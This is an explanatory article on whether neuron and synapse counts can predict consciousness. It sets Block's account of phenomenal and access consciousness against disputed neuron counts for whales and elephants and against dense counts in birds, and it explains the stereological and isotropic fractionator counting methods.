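# Do neuron and synapse counts predict consciousness? Human, whale and bird brains compared

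## What would it mean for a neuron count to predict consciousness?

A neuron count is an estimate of how many nerve cells an animal's brain contains. Some people treat these counts as a guide to consciousness. They think a brain begins to have experiences once it has enough neurons, enough connections between them, or enough complexity of some other kind. Counts appeal partly because researchers can count the cells in any brain they can obtain, while nobody can directly observe another animal's experience.

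Whales, birds and humans make good test cases. Some whales have brains several times as heavy as a human's, but researchers disagree about how many neurons those brains hold. Birds have small brains with densely packed neurons. Humans can describe what they experience, so researchers can investigate which of their neurons matter to experience.

### Neurons, synapses and the parts of the brain

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals and influences other neurons at junctions called synapses. A Scientific American special edition on the brain puts the human total at about 100 trillion synapses, or more than a thousand per neuron.

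The cerebral cortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian forebrain. It is part of a larger division, the pallium, which birds also have. The mammalian pallium is mostly six-layered cortex (Güntürkün, 2020). Birds lack this kind of cortex, so a fair comparison between a crow and a monkey has to use the whole pallium in both. The cerebellum, a separate structure at the back of the brain, is much smaller than the cortex in humans but has far more densely packed neurons.

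For decades, textbooks said the human brain had 100 billion neurons. Herculano-Houzel (2009) recounts in *The Human Brain in Numbers* that she and another researcher asked senior neuroscientists in 2007 where the number came from, and none could cite an original source. Azevedo, Carvalho, Grinberg and colleagues (2009) reported the first direct count of a whole human brain in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells…*. They used the isotropic fractionator, which dissolves tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, and found an average of 86 billion neurons in adult men and about as many cells of other kinds.

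These neurons are spread very unevenly. By Herculano-Houzel's figures, the cortex weighs 1,233 grams, 82% of the brain, and holds about 16 billion neurons, 19% of the total. The cerebellum weighs 154 grams and holds about 69 billion. The rest of the brain, including the brainstem, holds the remaining billion or so. The cerebellum has roughly 35 times as many neurons per gram as the cortex, and most of the neurons in a human whole-brain count are in the cerebellum.

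The averages rest on very few brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, used the published summary to recover the four individual counts behind the 86 billion average, which range from 79 to 95 billion. He calculated that a sample this small only narrows the average for men to between 73 and 99 billion. Another group used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion neurons. The highest count among the women was below the lowest among the men. The women's brains were lighter, but Goriely found no clear relation between brain weight and neuron count within that group. Lent (2025), who led the group that studied the women, nevertheless defended the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*. He stressed how hard post-mortem work on human brains is and recommended caution in using such estimates.

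Estimates for the cortex vary even more. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, lists three studies with averages of about 10, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, and with individual counts from 7 to 32 billion. The figures of 86, 16 and 69 billion are precise enough to compare humans with animals whose counts are several times larger or smaller, but not to test a theory that depends on a difference of 10%.

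### Experience, access and intelligence

Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, distinguished two senses of the word "consciousness". Phenomenal consciousness is experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when one tastes coffee or has a toothache. Block thought that any much better definition would be circular, and that one can only point to examples. A state is access-conscious if its content is ready for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. Block did not require speech, because he wanted animals such as chimpanzees to be able to qualify.

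Block's main example was blindsight. People with damage to the primary visual cortex often report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet some can tell whether a line there is vertical or horizontal when an experimenter asks them to guess. They cannot use the information unprompted. Several authors had concluded that consciousness must be what makes information available for reasoning, since these patients are not conscious of the line and cannot reason with the information about it. Block replied that the patients lack both kinds of consciousness of the line, so the lack of access alone might explain what they cannot do.

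Block imagined "superblindsight" as a case of access without experience. A patient with this condition would prompt himself to guess what was in his blind area, and would simply know that there was a line there without any visual experience of it. Block knew of no actual case. His example of experience without access was a person deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been pounding outside for some time. On his account, the person heard the noise all along, but it became available for reasoning only at noon.

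Researchers have not settled whether phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness ever separate in real brains. Block (1996), in *How Not To Find the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, allowed that they might be the same thing in the brain, as water and H2O are. Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, still call it an open question whether one can extend beyond the other. Because the question about whales and birds is whether they have experiences at all, "consciousness" without an adjective here means phenomenal consciousness.

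Intelligence, meaning how well an animal learns, solves problems and adapts its behavior, differs from both. An animal might feel pain without being very intelligent, and an intelligent one might in principle feel nothing.

Much of the research on neuron counts is about intelligence. Herculano-Houzel compares the capuchin monkey with the capybara, a giant rodent. The capuchin's brain is lighter (52 grams to 75) but has more neurons (3.7 billion to 1.6 billion), and its behaviour is far more inventive. From such comparisons she argues that the absolute number of neurons is a better guide to cognitive ability than brain size, whether absolute or relative to the body. She adds that ability may rise steeply as neurons increase, and might show "a thresholding effect" when information processing reaches critical points. The threshold she means is for cognitive abilities, not consciousness. *Quantitative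 relationships in delphinid neocortex*, a study of neuron counts in pilot whales, also opens its discussion with the long dispute over dolphin "intelligence".

Even a perfect correlation between neuron count and intelligence would leave open whether an animal with few neurons feels anything. Linking intelligence to consciousness takes a further argument, which existing theories do little to supply. In *What Neuron Counts Can and Can’t Tell Us about Moral Weight*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Shriver observes that most leading theories of consciousness don't include neuron number.

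### Four claims about counts

"Neuron counts predict consciousness" can mean at least four things. In the table, N(x) is the neuron count for an animal x, and θ is a fixed number.

| Claim | What it comes to | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | If x is conscious, then N(x) ≥ θ | A conscious animal with a count below θ |
| Sufficiency | If N(x) ≥ θ, then x is conscious | An animal with a count of θ or more that is not conscious |
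| Correlation | Across species, a higher N(x) makes it likelier that x is conscious | A broad sample of species in which consciousness is no commoner at high counts than at low ones |
| Degree | If N(x) > N(y), then x is more conscious than y | Two animals of which the one with more neurons is no more conscious than the other |

The size-threshold view joins the minimum claim to the sufficiency claim and uses the same θ in both:

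x is conscious if and only if N(x) ≥ θ

One clear case of a conscious brain below the threshold N, or of an unconscious brain above it, is enough to refute the size-threshold view. This view is much stronger than the minimum claim alone. A person might think that a brain needs a million neurons to be conscious but that no number is enough on its own, because the neurons also have to be connected in the right way. On the size-threshold view, the connections matter only if N is a count of them.

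The view has to be about whether a brain is capable of consciousness. A person has as many neurons in dreamless sleep as when awake, so a neuron count can't predict whether that person is conscious at a given moment.

Supporters of a minimum also have to state a value for θ. Otherwise, they can lower it each time an animal with a smaller brain is found to be conscious, until at θ = 1 they claim only that consciousness requires at least one neuron. The lowest human whole-brain total that Goriely lists is about 62 billion neurons, from a woman without cognitive impairment. If that count is accurate, no whole-brain threshold for consciousness can be higher.

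The correlation claim can hold despite exceptions, so testing it requires many species. Close relatives tend to have similar brains, so ten species of crow are not ten independent tests. A correlation also wouldn't show which neurons matter. Herculano-Houzel reports in a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) that in most of the mammals she had examined, the cerebellum has about four neurons for every one in the cortex, and the two totals rise together. Even if consciousness depended on the cortex alone, the number of cerebellar neurons would still correlate with it.

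The degree claim appears mostly in arguments about how much the interests of different animals count. Shriver quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who asked whether cows might be "more conscious" than chickens and noted that cows have about six times as many cortical neurons, which would matter if consciousness scales with neuron number. To test such a claim, we need to know whether "more conscious" means feeling stronger pain, perceiving finer detail or experiencing more things at once. Shriver points out that more neurons need not mean stronger pain, because a brain could gain neurons without any change in the central processes behind pleasure and pain. The degree claim and the threshold claim also don't imply each other, since consciousness might fade gradually as counts fall, or every brain above a threshold might be conscious to the same degree.

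### Which neurons, or which synapses?

All four claims are incomplete until they specify what N counts, as the African elephant shows. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in its brain, three times the human average, but 251 billion of them are in the cerebellum. The elephant's cortex has only 5.6 billion, according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, about a third of the usual figure for the human cortex.

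If we count neurons in the whole brain, any threshold for consciousness low enough to include humans also includes elephants. If we count only neurons in the pallium, which in mammals is mostly cortex, a threshold of 10 billion (chosen purely for illustration) includes the average human but excludes elephants. Counting synapses instead may change the order again. The few measurements that Herculano-Houzel cites in *In the Light of Evolution* suggest that synapses are about equally dense in the brains of different species. If so, larger brains have more synapses, and elephants and large whales have more than humans.

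There can be good reasons to prefer one count to another. For example, evidence that the cerebellum contributes little to experience is a reason to leave out its neurons. But the choice has to come before any judgment about which animals are conscious. If a supporter starts with whole-brain neurons, switches to neurons in the pallium because elephants don't fit, and then switches to synapses because birds don't fit, they are no longer defending a particular threshold, and no observation could count against their claim.

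### Evidence that does not rest on counts

The refuting observations in the table are useful only if a researcher can tell whether the animal is conscious without looking at the count. Someone who believes whales are conscious because their brains are huge argues in a circle if they then cite whales as proof that huge brains are conscious. The same is true of someone who dismisses a bird's apparent experiences because its brain is small and then lists the bird among the unconscious animals with small brains.

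The usual independent evidence of consciousness in people is what they say, but researchers can train animals to report what they perceive in other ways. Fitch and colleagues describe monkeys that learned to hold down a button whenever they saw a face. Experimenters then showed a face to one eye and a house to the other. People shown such a pair say they see first one picture and then the other, although neither picture changes, and the monkeys pressed and released the button as if they saw the same alternation. *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird* (Nieder, Wagener and Rinnert, 2020) reports single neurons in crows whose activity matched the birds' perception of whether a stimulus was there. Neither result depends on how many neurons the animal has.

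A button press most directly shows access, because the information is controlling an action. Inferring experience as well assumes that access and experience go together in monkeys and crows, as they seem to in people. If superblindsight is even conceivable, logic alone does not guarantee that they do. But Block could find no real patient who has it, which is some reason to accept the inference anyway.

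Evidence that an animal is not conscious is much harder to get. An animal that fails every test of report may have experiences it cannot act on, and Block declined to assume "that if you don't say it you haven't got it". The size-threshold view's claim that θ neurons are necessary for consciousness is therefore easier to refute than its claim that they are sufficient. Good evidence of experience in one small-brained bird is enough to rule out any θ above that bird's neuron count. A whale that showed no sign of experience would not refute the sufficiency claim, however many neurons it had, because the test might be at fault. Human patients are more useful for testing sufficiency, since those who recover can sometimes say afterwards whether they experienced anything.

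## Do whales have fewer neurons than humans?

The answer depends on the species, the part of the brain and the counting method. Minke whales have fewer neurons in the cerebral cortex than the average human by both of the main counting methods, although the two results differ fourfold. Published figures for pilot whales and killer whales range from about 3 billion to about 43 billion cortical neurons, compared with a human average of 16 billion.

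If the high figures are right, any cortical neuron threshold for consciousness that is low enough to include humans also includes pilot whales and killer whales. But a threshold of 10 billion neurons would exclude every whale if the low figures are right.

Zoologists divide whales into two groups. Baleen whales, such as the minke, fin and blue whales, filter small prey from the water. Toothed whales include porpoises, belugas, sperm whales and dolphins. Most of the uncertainty about neuron counts concerns pilot whales and killer whales, which are large dolphins.

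### Stereology: counting in slices

In stereology, a researcher measures the volume of a structure, counts the cells in tiny samples of it, and multiplies. The pilot whale study, *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, used ten long-finned pilot whales from a hunt in the Faroe Islands. The researchers took one hemisphere of each brain, chosen at random, and cut it into slabs a centimetre thick. They laid a grid of points over each slab and counted the points that landed on neocortex, which makes up nearly all of a whale's cortex. The volume is

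V = t × a × P

where t is the thickness of a slab, a is the area that each point stands for, and P is the number of points that landed on neocortex.

To find the density of neurons, they took wedges from every second slab, cut these into small bars, picked ten bars and sliced one thin section from each. Under the microscope they placed a counting frame at random positions on the sections and focused down through the tissue, so that each frame marked out a small box. They identified neurons by eye, from the pale material around the nucleus and the dark spot at its centre. The density is

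D = Q / (f × h × n)

where Q is the number of neurons counted, f is the area of the frame (4,500 square micrometres), h is the depth of the box (20 micrometres) and n is the number of boxes.

The average density was 30.9 million neurons per cubic centimetre and the average volume was 1,209 cubic centimetres:

30.9 million × 1,209 ≈ 37 billion neurons

The published average for the ten whales is 37.2 billion neocortical neurons, with a range of 29.1 to 46.3 billion. The same method gives about 20 billion for the human neocortex.

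These totals come from very small samples. The researchers counted an average of 198 neurons per brain, so each neuron counted represents almost 190 million in the total. At the density they found, a box holds about three neurons, which means they looked at roughly 70 boxes per whale. Together, those boxes have about the volume of a grain of fine sand.

Two members of the team had already published a cell count for the minke whale's neocortex. In *Total neocortical cell number in the mysticete brain*, Eriksen and Pakkenberg (2007) estimated an average of 12.8 billion neurons and 98.2 billion glia, the brain's supporting cells, from five brains.

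The highest estimate for any whale, about 43 billion neurons, is for the killer whale and comes from a rougher procedure. In *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums*, Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues (2019) reported counts from the mid-1980s, made at only four sites in the cortex of one adult female, two in areas for hearing and two in areas for movement. The average density was 16,270 neurons per cubic millimetre. Grey matter, which holds most of the cortex's neurons, made up 44% of the 6,215-gram brain, or about 2,640 cubic centimetres. Multiplying the average density by this volume gives the estimate of 43 billion.

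The same calculation gives a much lower figure, about 9 billion cortical neurons, for Cuvier's beaked whale, a toothed whale. Its brain weighs 2,004 grams and is 42% cortical grey matter, which has 11,282 neurons per cubic millimetre. So even estimates based on slice counts don't give every toothed whale more cortical neurons than humans.

### The isotropic fractionator: counting in a suspension

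The isotropic fractionator doesn't require researchers to choose where in the tissue to look. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to the right half of the brain of one adult male from Iceland's commercial hunt. The brain was removed and placed in fixative within about an hour of death.

The team separated the cerebellum and brainstem from the rest of the brain and cut the cortex into 148 blocks. They separated each block's grey matter from its white matter, which consists mostly of the fibres that connect neurons. They weighed each piece and ground it in detergent, which left a suspension of loose cell nuclei. Since a brain cell normally has one nucleus, they could count the cells by counting the nuclei.

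They then added a fluorescent dye that binds to DNA, shook the liquid until the nuclei were evenly spread, and counted the nuclei in four small samples. Multiplying the average concentration by the volume of the liquid gave the total number of cells. To find out how many were neurons, they used an antibody that attaches to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most types of neuron, and checked at least 500 nuclei from each suspension:

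neurons = nuclei per millilitre × millilitres of suspension × share of nuclei with NeuN

They added up the pieces and doubled the result to allow for the other half of the brain. The cortical grey matter weighed 1,136.5 grams, or 1,136,500 milligrams, and had an average of 2,367 neurons per milligram:

2,367 × 1,136,500 ≈ 2.7 billion neurons

The white matter added 0.46 billion neurons, some of which probably came from grey matter that the dissection left attached. The total for the cortex is 3.2 billion, including the hippocampus and amygdala, which contribute very little.

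| Part of the brain | Minke whale: mass | Minke whale: neurons | Human: neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex | 2,052 g | 3.2 billion | 16 billion |
| Cerebellum | 416 g | 54.2 billion | 69 billion |
| Rest of brain | 216 g | 0.09 billion | about 1 billion |
| Whole brain | 2,684 g | 57.5 billion | 86 billion |

This whale had fewer neurons than the average human in every part of its brain. Its whole-brain total was also below 62 billion, the lowest that Goriely lists for any human. Its cortex had about as many neurons as a baboon's (2.9 billion), although its brain was almost 18 times as heavy as a baboon's.

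More than 94% of the whale's neurons were in the cerebellum, which had 17 neurons for every one in the cortex, compared with the usual four. Outside the cerebellum and cortex, the brain had less than a third of the neurons the researchers expected from the number in the cortex. They suggest this may be because whales have no limbs.

### The scaling rule

A cortex that is much heavier than a human's can have a fifth as many neurons because neurons take up more room in some groups of mammals than in others. Researchers describe the relationship with a scaling rule, an equation that links the mass of a brain structure to its number of neurons across species. For the cortex of mammals other than primates, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues give

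mass ∝ N^1.576

where N is the number of neurons. In these animals, a cortex with twice as many neurons is about three times as heavy, because the neurons also get bigger. Among primates the exponent is only 1.087, so twice as many neurons need little more than twice the mass. For a cortex of the minke's mass, the non-primate rule gives 3.4 billion neurons and the primate rule gives 35.9 billion. The count of 3.2 billion fits the first and is nowhere near the second.

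The group predicted neuron counts for whales years before it published a count for one, while its work on whale brains was still under way. In 2014, Kazu, Maldonado and colleagues published *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*, which reported neuron counts for a pig, three antelopes and a young giraffe. Artiodactyls, the even-toed hoofed mammals, are the whales' closest living relatives on land. Using data from these animals (without the giraffe, which wasn't fully grown) and from rodents, elephants' smaller relatives and others, the team predicted about 1 billion cortical neurons for the harbour porpoise, 1.8 billion for the bottlenose dolphin and 3 billion for the short-finned pilot whale.

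The 2025 study uses a version of the rule that needs only the mass of the whole brain in grams:

N = e^17.052 × M^0.600

The first term is about 25.4 million. For a killer whale's brain of 6,052 grams, the second is about 186, so the equation predicts 4.7 billion cortical neurons. It predicts 5.2 billion for the fin whale, 5.1 billion for the blue whale, 3.0 billion for the short-finned pilot whale and 2.7 billion for the beluga.

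Predictions like these can be far off. In Nautilus' *The Paradox of the Elephant Brain*, Herculano-Houzel recalls that before her group counted the neurons in the African elephant's cortex, they thought it might have as few as 3 billion. They found 5.6 billion. The primate version of the brain-mass equation gives humans 24.5 billion cortical neurons, about 50% more than the group counted. Raccoons have about twice as many cortical neurons as the non-primate rule predicts, and brown bears have about a quarter as many as it predicts.

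But the errors would have to be even larger for these whales to match humans. A fin whale would need about three times its predicted number of neurons, and a pilot whale more than five times. The group reports only two clear exceptions for the cortex, the raccoon and the brown bear. Of these, only the raccoon has more neurons than predicted, and it has twice as many.

The rule doesn't exclude a count above 3 billion for the minke, either. An early study of the fin whale found 6,500 to 7,000 neurons per milligram of cortex, and Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues note that such densities would still fall within their 95% prediction interval. At those densities, the minke's grey matter would contain 7 or 8 billion neurons. The rule therefore supports the claim that minkes have fewer neurons than humans more strongly than it supports any exact count.

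### Does undersampling explain the high counts?

Kazu and colleagues argued in 2014 that Eriksen and Pakkenberg's earlier minke figure came from undersampling, and the 2025 study makes the same argument. Eriksen and Pakkenberg used 12 or 13 sections out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons in any one brain. Neuron density varies across the cortex, so a few tiny samples may not represent the whole. The 2025 study also argues that the counting frames were too small, averaging less than one neuron each.

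That last figure depends on a guess in the 2025 study that there were about 20 frames per section, or 240 to 260 in all. Kazu and colleagues had put the total at about 100 frames for the entire cortex, which would mean about two neurons per frame.

A more serious difficulty is that undersampling makes an estimate less precise without necessarily making it too high. If the frames are placed at random, a sample is as likely to give too low a count as too high a one. Counting 198 neurons gives a random error of about 7%, and the error calculated for the pilot whale totals was 8%. Even the lowest whale had 29.1 billion neurons, almost ten times the 3 billion that the scaling rule gives for a close relative. Random error can't produce overestimates that large in all ten whales. Either pilot whales have far more neurons than the rule predicts, or something in the procedure inflated every count.

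The two minke whale counts differ in both grey matter volume and neuron density. Kazu and colleagues report that the 2007 study found about 8,000 neurons per cubic millimetre in 1,622 cubic centimetres of grey matter. The 2025 whale had about two-thirds as much grey matter and less than a third of the density. The difference in volume might reflect the animals, how the tissue was preserved or how each team measured it, but the difference in density is harder to explain. The densest block of grey matter in the 2025 whale had 4,510 neurons per milligram, so sampling only that block would still have given a density well below the 2007 figure. To produce that figure, the counting frames would have had to land mainly on the densest layers within the blocks, which random placement is meant to prevent.

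Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues point out that the two methods give much closer counts for glia than for neurons. They found 133.5 billion non-neuronal cells in the minke's cortex and estimate that a third of them belong to blood vessels. That leaves about 89 billion glia, close to the stereological estimate of 98.2 billion. They conclude that their own method can't have lost many cells, and that the stereological sampling frames were large enough for the common glia but not for the scarcer neurons.

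These two counts may not cover the same tissue. Of the 133.5 billion cells, 85.4 billion were in the white matter, but in the pilot whale study the researchers counted neurons and glia only in the grey matter. If Eriksen and Pakkenberg did the same for the minke, their 98.2 billion glia should be compared with the roughly 32 billion glia among the 47.5 billion non-neuronal cells in the grey matter. The stereological count would then be about three times the suspension count for glia and nearly five times for neurons. That would suggest either a stereological error affecting all cells, such as a mistake about the volume of tissue in each box, or a loss of nuclei of every kind in the suspension.

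The fractionator could also undercount neurons by failing to recognise them. The NeuN antibody marks most types of neuron but not all, and the method counts any unmarked neuron as another kind of cell. But the antibody would have had to miss about seven in ten of the 2025 whale's cortical neurons to account for the whole difference in density from the 2007 study. That seems unlikely, because the tissue was fresh and the same antibody had given the group consistent results in other mammals. It would also be a remarkable coincidence if the resulting undercount almost exactly matched the number of neurons the group had predicted for a cortex of that size.

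However, consistency with other species is weaker evidence than it may seem, because each method's whale counts roughly fit its own counts for other species. The pilot whale study compared stereological counts from rats, pigs, macaques, humans and other animals, and found that pilot whales have slightly fewer neurons than expected from their brain weight. The fractionator comparison is stronger evidence, because its rule is based on dozens of species and came before the whale count, while the stereological comparison used few species and included the disputed minke and porpoise figures.

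According to Ridgway and colleagues, researchers who tried both methods on human and macaque tissue found no consistent difference when they took enough samples. The obvious test is to use both on the same whale, which may be possible because the 2025 team kept the left half of the minke's brain for work on tissue sections. A good stereological count of that half should come out near 1.6 billion cortical neurons if the fractionator is accurate, and several times higher if it isn't.

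The other weakness of the 2025 count is that it comes from one animal. The researchers expect individuals of a species to differ by 20% to 50%, which is too little to explain a fourfold gap. An unusual whale might have 2 or 5 billion cortical neurons, but a whale with 3 billion is unlikely in a species that averages 13 billion. Another laboratory should still repeat the count, because the same group developed the method, made the prediction and did the count.

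The fractionator figure for the minke whale is the more credible of the two, although undersampling doesn't fully explain the error in the other. Minkes have fewer cortical neurons than the average human by either figure, since 12.8 billion is also below both human averages.

### The missing count for toothed whales

The minke is a baleen whale, and the counts that exceed the human average all come from dolphins, which are toothed whales. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues extend their rule to toothed whales because the two groups' brains are broadly similar in structure, but they call this a working hypothesis that needs testing in more species.

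The group's one fractionator result for a toothed whale comes from a 2018 dissertation, in which Avelino-de-Souza reported 11.8 billion cortical neurons for a short-finned pilot whale, four times the predicted number. Herculano-Houzel explained the figure in an email that appears in Darwinian Conservatism's *Do the Large Cetacean Brains Deny the "Human Advantage"* (2026), a blog post about the dispute. She recalled that the brain had been in fixative for a very long time and that its nuclei were "very autofluorescent", meaning they glowed without dye. The team could count the nuclei but couldn't be certain what fraction were neurons.

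The explanation is plausible, because telling neurons from other cells depends on seeing a fluorescent marker. But she gave it from memory, after the number had contradicted her prediction, so the figure should not count as evidence for either side. Even if it is accurate, 11.8 billion is less than the human average and less than a third of the stereological figure for the long-finned pilot whale.

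Herculano-Houzel added that her group now had a better specimen, a beluga, from which it could get a proper estimate. As of that email, in January 2026, the count was not yet available. Until it or a similar count appears, there is no reliable fractionator count for any toothed whale.

The slice counts for toothed whales also have problems. A 2010 study by the laboratory that counted neurons in minke and pilot whales estimated that the harbour porpoise has about 15 billion cortical neurons, almost as many as a human, in a far smaller brain. Ridgway and colleagues, whose killer whale figure is the highest of all, call this count "rather extreme" and repeat the suspicion that it was based on too few counted cells. Results for the bottlenose dolphin vary widely. Ridgway's team found about 17,000 neurons per cubic millimetre in the areas they sampled, while an earlier study of one adult's visual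 cortex found almost 70,000.

The killer whale figure is too high, according to the 2025 study, because of how Ridgway's team averaged neuron density. Ridgway's team found the density in each layer of the cortex and took a simple average, as though all the layers were equally thick. In whales, the outermost layer is thick and has hardly any neurons, with 494 per cubic millimetre in the killer whale compared with 11,490 to 37,165 in the layers below. A simple average gives this layer too little weight.

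But correcting the average would probably still leave the killer whale with more cortical neurons than humans. If the outermost layer took up a third of the cortex, and the rest were only as dense as the sparsest layer beneath it, the total would still be about 21 billion. For the total to be as low as the 4.7 billion predicted by the scaling rule, the four sites would have to be very unrepresentative, or the counts within the layers several times too high.

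Ridgway's results also give a reason to doubt that one rule fits all whales. Bigger brains usually have a lower density of neurons, but the killer whale had a higher density than the beaked whale, whose brain is only a third of the size. The team treated both brains in the same way, so an error common to the two would not explain the difference. On the team's figures, the killer whale has nearly five times as many cortical neurons as the beaked whale, compared with about twice as many under the scaling rule. If the beaked whale follows the rule and the ratio between the two is right, the killer whale has about 11 billion. This estimate is rough because it comes from one animal of each species, but it shows that a dolphin such as the killer whale could exceed the rule considerably and still have fewer cortical neurons than a human.

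### Whole brains, and the elephant

Nearly all of this dispute is about the cortex. The cerebellum contributes more to the whole-brain count, so some dolphins may well have more neurons in total than humans even if the low cortical counts are correct.

A killer whale's cerebellum weighs 753 grams, according to Ridgway and colleagues. At the density of the minke's cerebellum, it would hold 98 billion neurons. Density tends to fall as the cerebellum gets larger, and adjusting for this with the 2025 study's own rule lowers the estimate to about 87 billion, still slightly more than the 86 billion in an average human's whole brain. For the bottlenose dolphin, Ridgway's team used an older measurement of density to estimate that its cerebellum has about 20% more neurons than the human cerebellum. These figures are calculated from density and size, and no one has counted the neurons in either species'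 whole brain with the fractionator, but they are enough to show that the minke's total can't stand for all whales.

The African elephant is a more extreme case, with 257 billion neurons in its brain but only 5.6 billion in the cortex. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues got these figures by counting the neurons in half of one adult male's brain with the fractionator and doubling the result. The elephant's cortex is about twice as heavy as a human's, and its cerebellum has about 45 neurons for every one in the cortex.

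### The counts compared

The table compares each figure with the human average for the same region. For the cortex, that average is about 16 billion neurons by the fractionator and 20 billion by stereology. The predictions come from the brain-mass equation, except for the harbour porpoise, where the table uses the 2014 prediction from cortex size because it is more reliable.

| Species | Region | Method | Brains | Neurons (billions) | Fewer than humans? |
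|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minke whale | Cortex | Stereology | 5 | 12.8 | Yes |
| Minke whale | Cortex | Fractionator | 1 | 3.2 | Yes |
| Minke whale | Cerebellum | Fractionator | 1 | 54.2 | Yes |
| Minke whale | Whole brain | Fractionator | 1 | 57.5 | Yes |
| Long-finned pilot whale | Cortex | Stereology | 10 | 37.2 | No |
| Short-finned pilot whale | Cortex | Fractionator, old specimen | 1 | 11.8 | Yes, if the count is sound |
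| Short-finned pilot whale | Cortex | Prediction | – | 3.0 | Yes, if the rule holds |
| Killer whale | Cortex | Slices from four sites | 1 | about 43 | No |
| Killer whale | Cortex | Prediction | – | 4.7 | Yes, if the rule holds |
| Harbour porpoise | Cortex | Stereology | not given | about 15 | Yes, narrowly |
| Harbour porpoise | Cortex | Prediction | – | 1.0 | Yes, if the rule holds |
| Fin whale | Cortex | Prediction | – | 5.2 | Yes, if the rule holds |
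| African elephant | Cortex | Fractionator | 1 | 5.6 | Yes |
| African elephant | Cerebellum | Fractionator | 1 | 251 | No |
| African elephant | Whole brain | Fractionator | 1 | 257 | No |

There is good evidence for fewer neurons than in humans in the four minke rows and in the elephant's cortex. The elephant's cerebellum and whole brain clearly have more. Pilot whales and killer whales more likely than not have fewer cortical neurons than humans, given how well the minke fits the rule and how uncertain the slice counts are, but a single good count from a dolphin could overturn this.

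## How many neurons fit in a bird's small brain?

A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams, roughly a quarter as much as a capuchin monkey's, but it has more than half as many neurons. The raven's pallium has about as many neurons as the capuchin's. Researchers disagree much less about bird neuron counts than about whale counts, partly because they can process a bird's small brain whole and use several birds for each species.

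### The count of 28 species

In *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) counted the neurons of 11 parrots, 13 songbirds and four other birds, including a pigeon and an emu. Songbirds include the corvids, the family of crows, ravens, jays and magpies. The team used the isotropic fractionator, the method that produced the lower minke whale count. They cut each brain into regions before dissolving it so they could count the neurons in the pallium separately. They then compared their results with published counts for mammals.

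Parrots and songbirds had on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. *Why birds are smart* (Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose, 2024) gives the example of the rook, a corvid, and the marmoset, a small monkey. Both have brains of about 8 grams, but the rook has about 820 million neurons in its pallium and the marmoset about 245 million.

Three of the species show the range of the 2016 counts:

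| Bird | Brain mass | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in pallium | Share in pallium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldcrest | 0.36 g | 164 million | 64 million | 39% |
| Raven | 14 g | 2.17 billion | 1.20 billion | 55% |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 3.14 billion | 1.92 billion | 61% |

The goldcrest, a songbird that weighs 4.5 grams, has twice as many neurons as a 90-kilogram Nile crocodile (Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues, 2022, *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*).

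News reports sometimes confuse neuron counts for the whole brain with counts for the pallium. *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons*, an article by Lewis in The Scientist, gives the range for the parrots' pallium as 227 million to 3.14 billion neurons. Those are whole-brain totals, and the upper figure, for the macaw, is more than 60% higher than its pallial count.

The pallium's share of the brain's neurons is much higher in these birds than in humans (19%) or the minke whale (under 6%). Güntürkün and colleagues put it at 78% for songbirds, but that doesn't fit the 2016 counts, in which the raven's 55% is the highest of any songbird. Mammals have a lower share because so many of their neurons are in the cerebellum. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit*, which reanalyses the 2016 data, reports 1.6 pallial neurons per cerebellar neuron in parrots, 0.98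 in songbirds, 0.7 in other birds and 0.26 in mammals. So if the neurons that matter for consciousness are in the pallium, comparisons of whole-brain counts are biased towards mammals.

To find out how these differences arose, Kverková and colleagues counted neurons in 107 species of reptile and 37 more species of bird, and added published figures to reach 251 species. Birds and mammals had about 20 times as many neurons as reptiles of the same body size. The team found only four large shifts in the number of neurons for a given body size in over 300 million years. One came with the first birds and another with the first mammals. The other two came later, in primates and in a group of land birds that includes parrots, songbirds, owls, falcons and hawks. Crows and monkeys therefore gained their extra neurons independently. In the land birds, the later gain was in the forebrain, with no matching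 gain in the cerebellum.

### Layers, columns and clusters

The mammalian cortex has six layers. Neurons that lie above one another connect closely and form columns, and long horizontal fibres link these columns. In most of the bird pallium, neurons are instead grouped in clusters called nuclei, which are unrelated to the nuclei of single cells.

Researchers long assumed that birds had nothing like the layered arrangement of the mammalian cortex. Güntürkün and colleagues describe more recent work showing that this was wrong for part of the pallium. Researchers traced connections between neurons and used polarised light to image the direction of fibres. They found layers and columns throughout the areas that process sight, sound and touch, with horizontal and vertical fibres crossing at right angles. These areas make up more than half of the pallium's volume. The circuits were nearly identical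 in pigeons and barn owls, which are only distantly related.

The bird pallium resembles mammalian cortex, with some differences. The layer that receives sensory input gets a great deal of feedback from the other layers in birds, but little in mammals. Part of the birds' sensory pallium also lacks an output layer and sends its signals out through a separate cluster of cells, the arcopallium.

The associative areas, which lie between the sensory and motor systems and combine information from several sources, have no layers or columns. They include the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), which works much like the mammalian prefrontal cortex. Its neurons hold information over short delays and respond to abstract rules, and Nieder and colleagues made their crow recordings there. The NCL and the prefrontal cortex evolved separately. If Güntürkün and colleagues are right that corvids and parrots match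 great apes in reasoning and planning, complex cognition doesn't require a six-layered cortex.

### How many of the neurons are associative?

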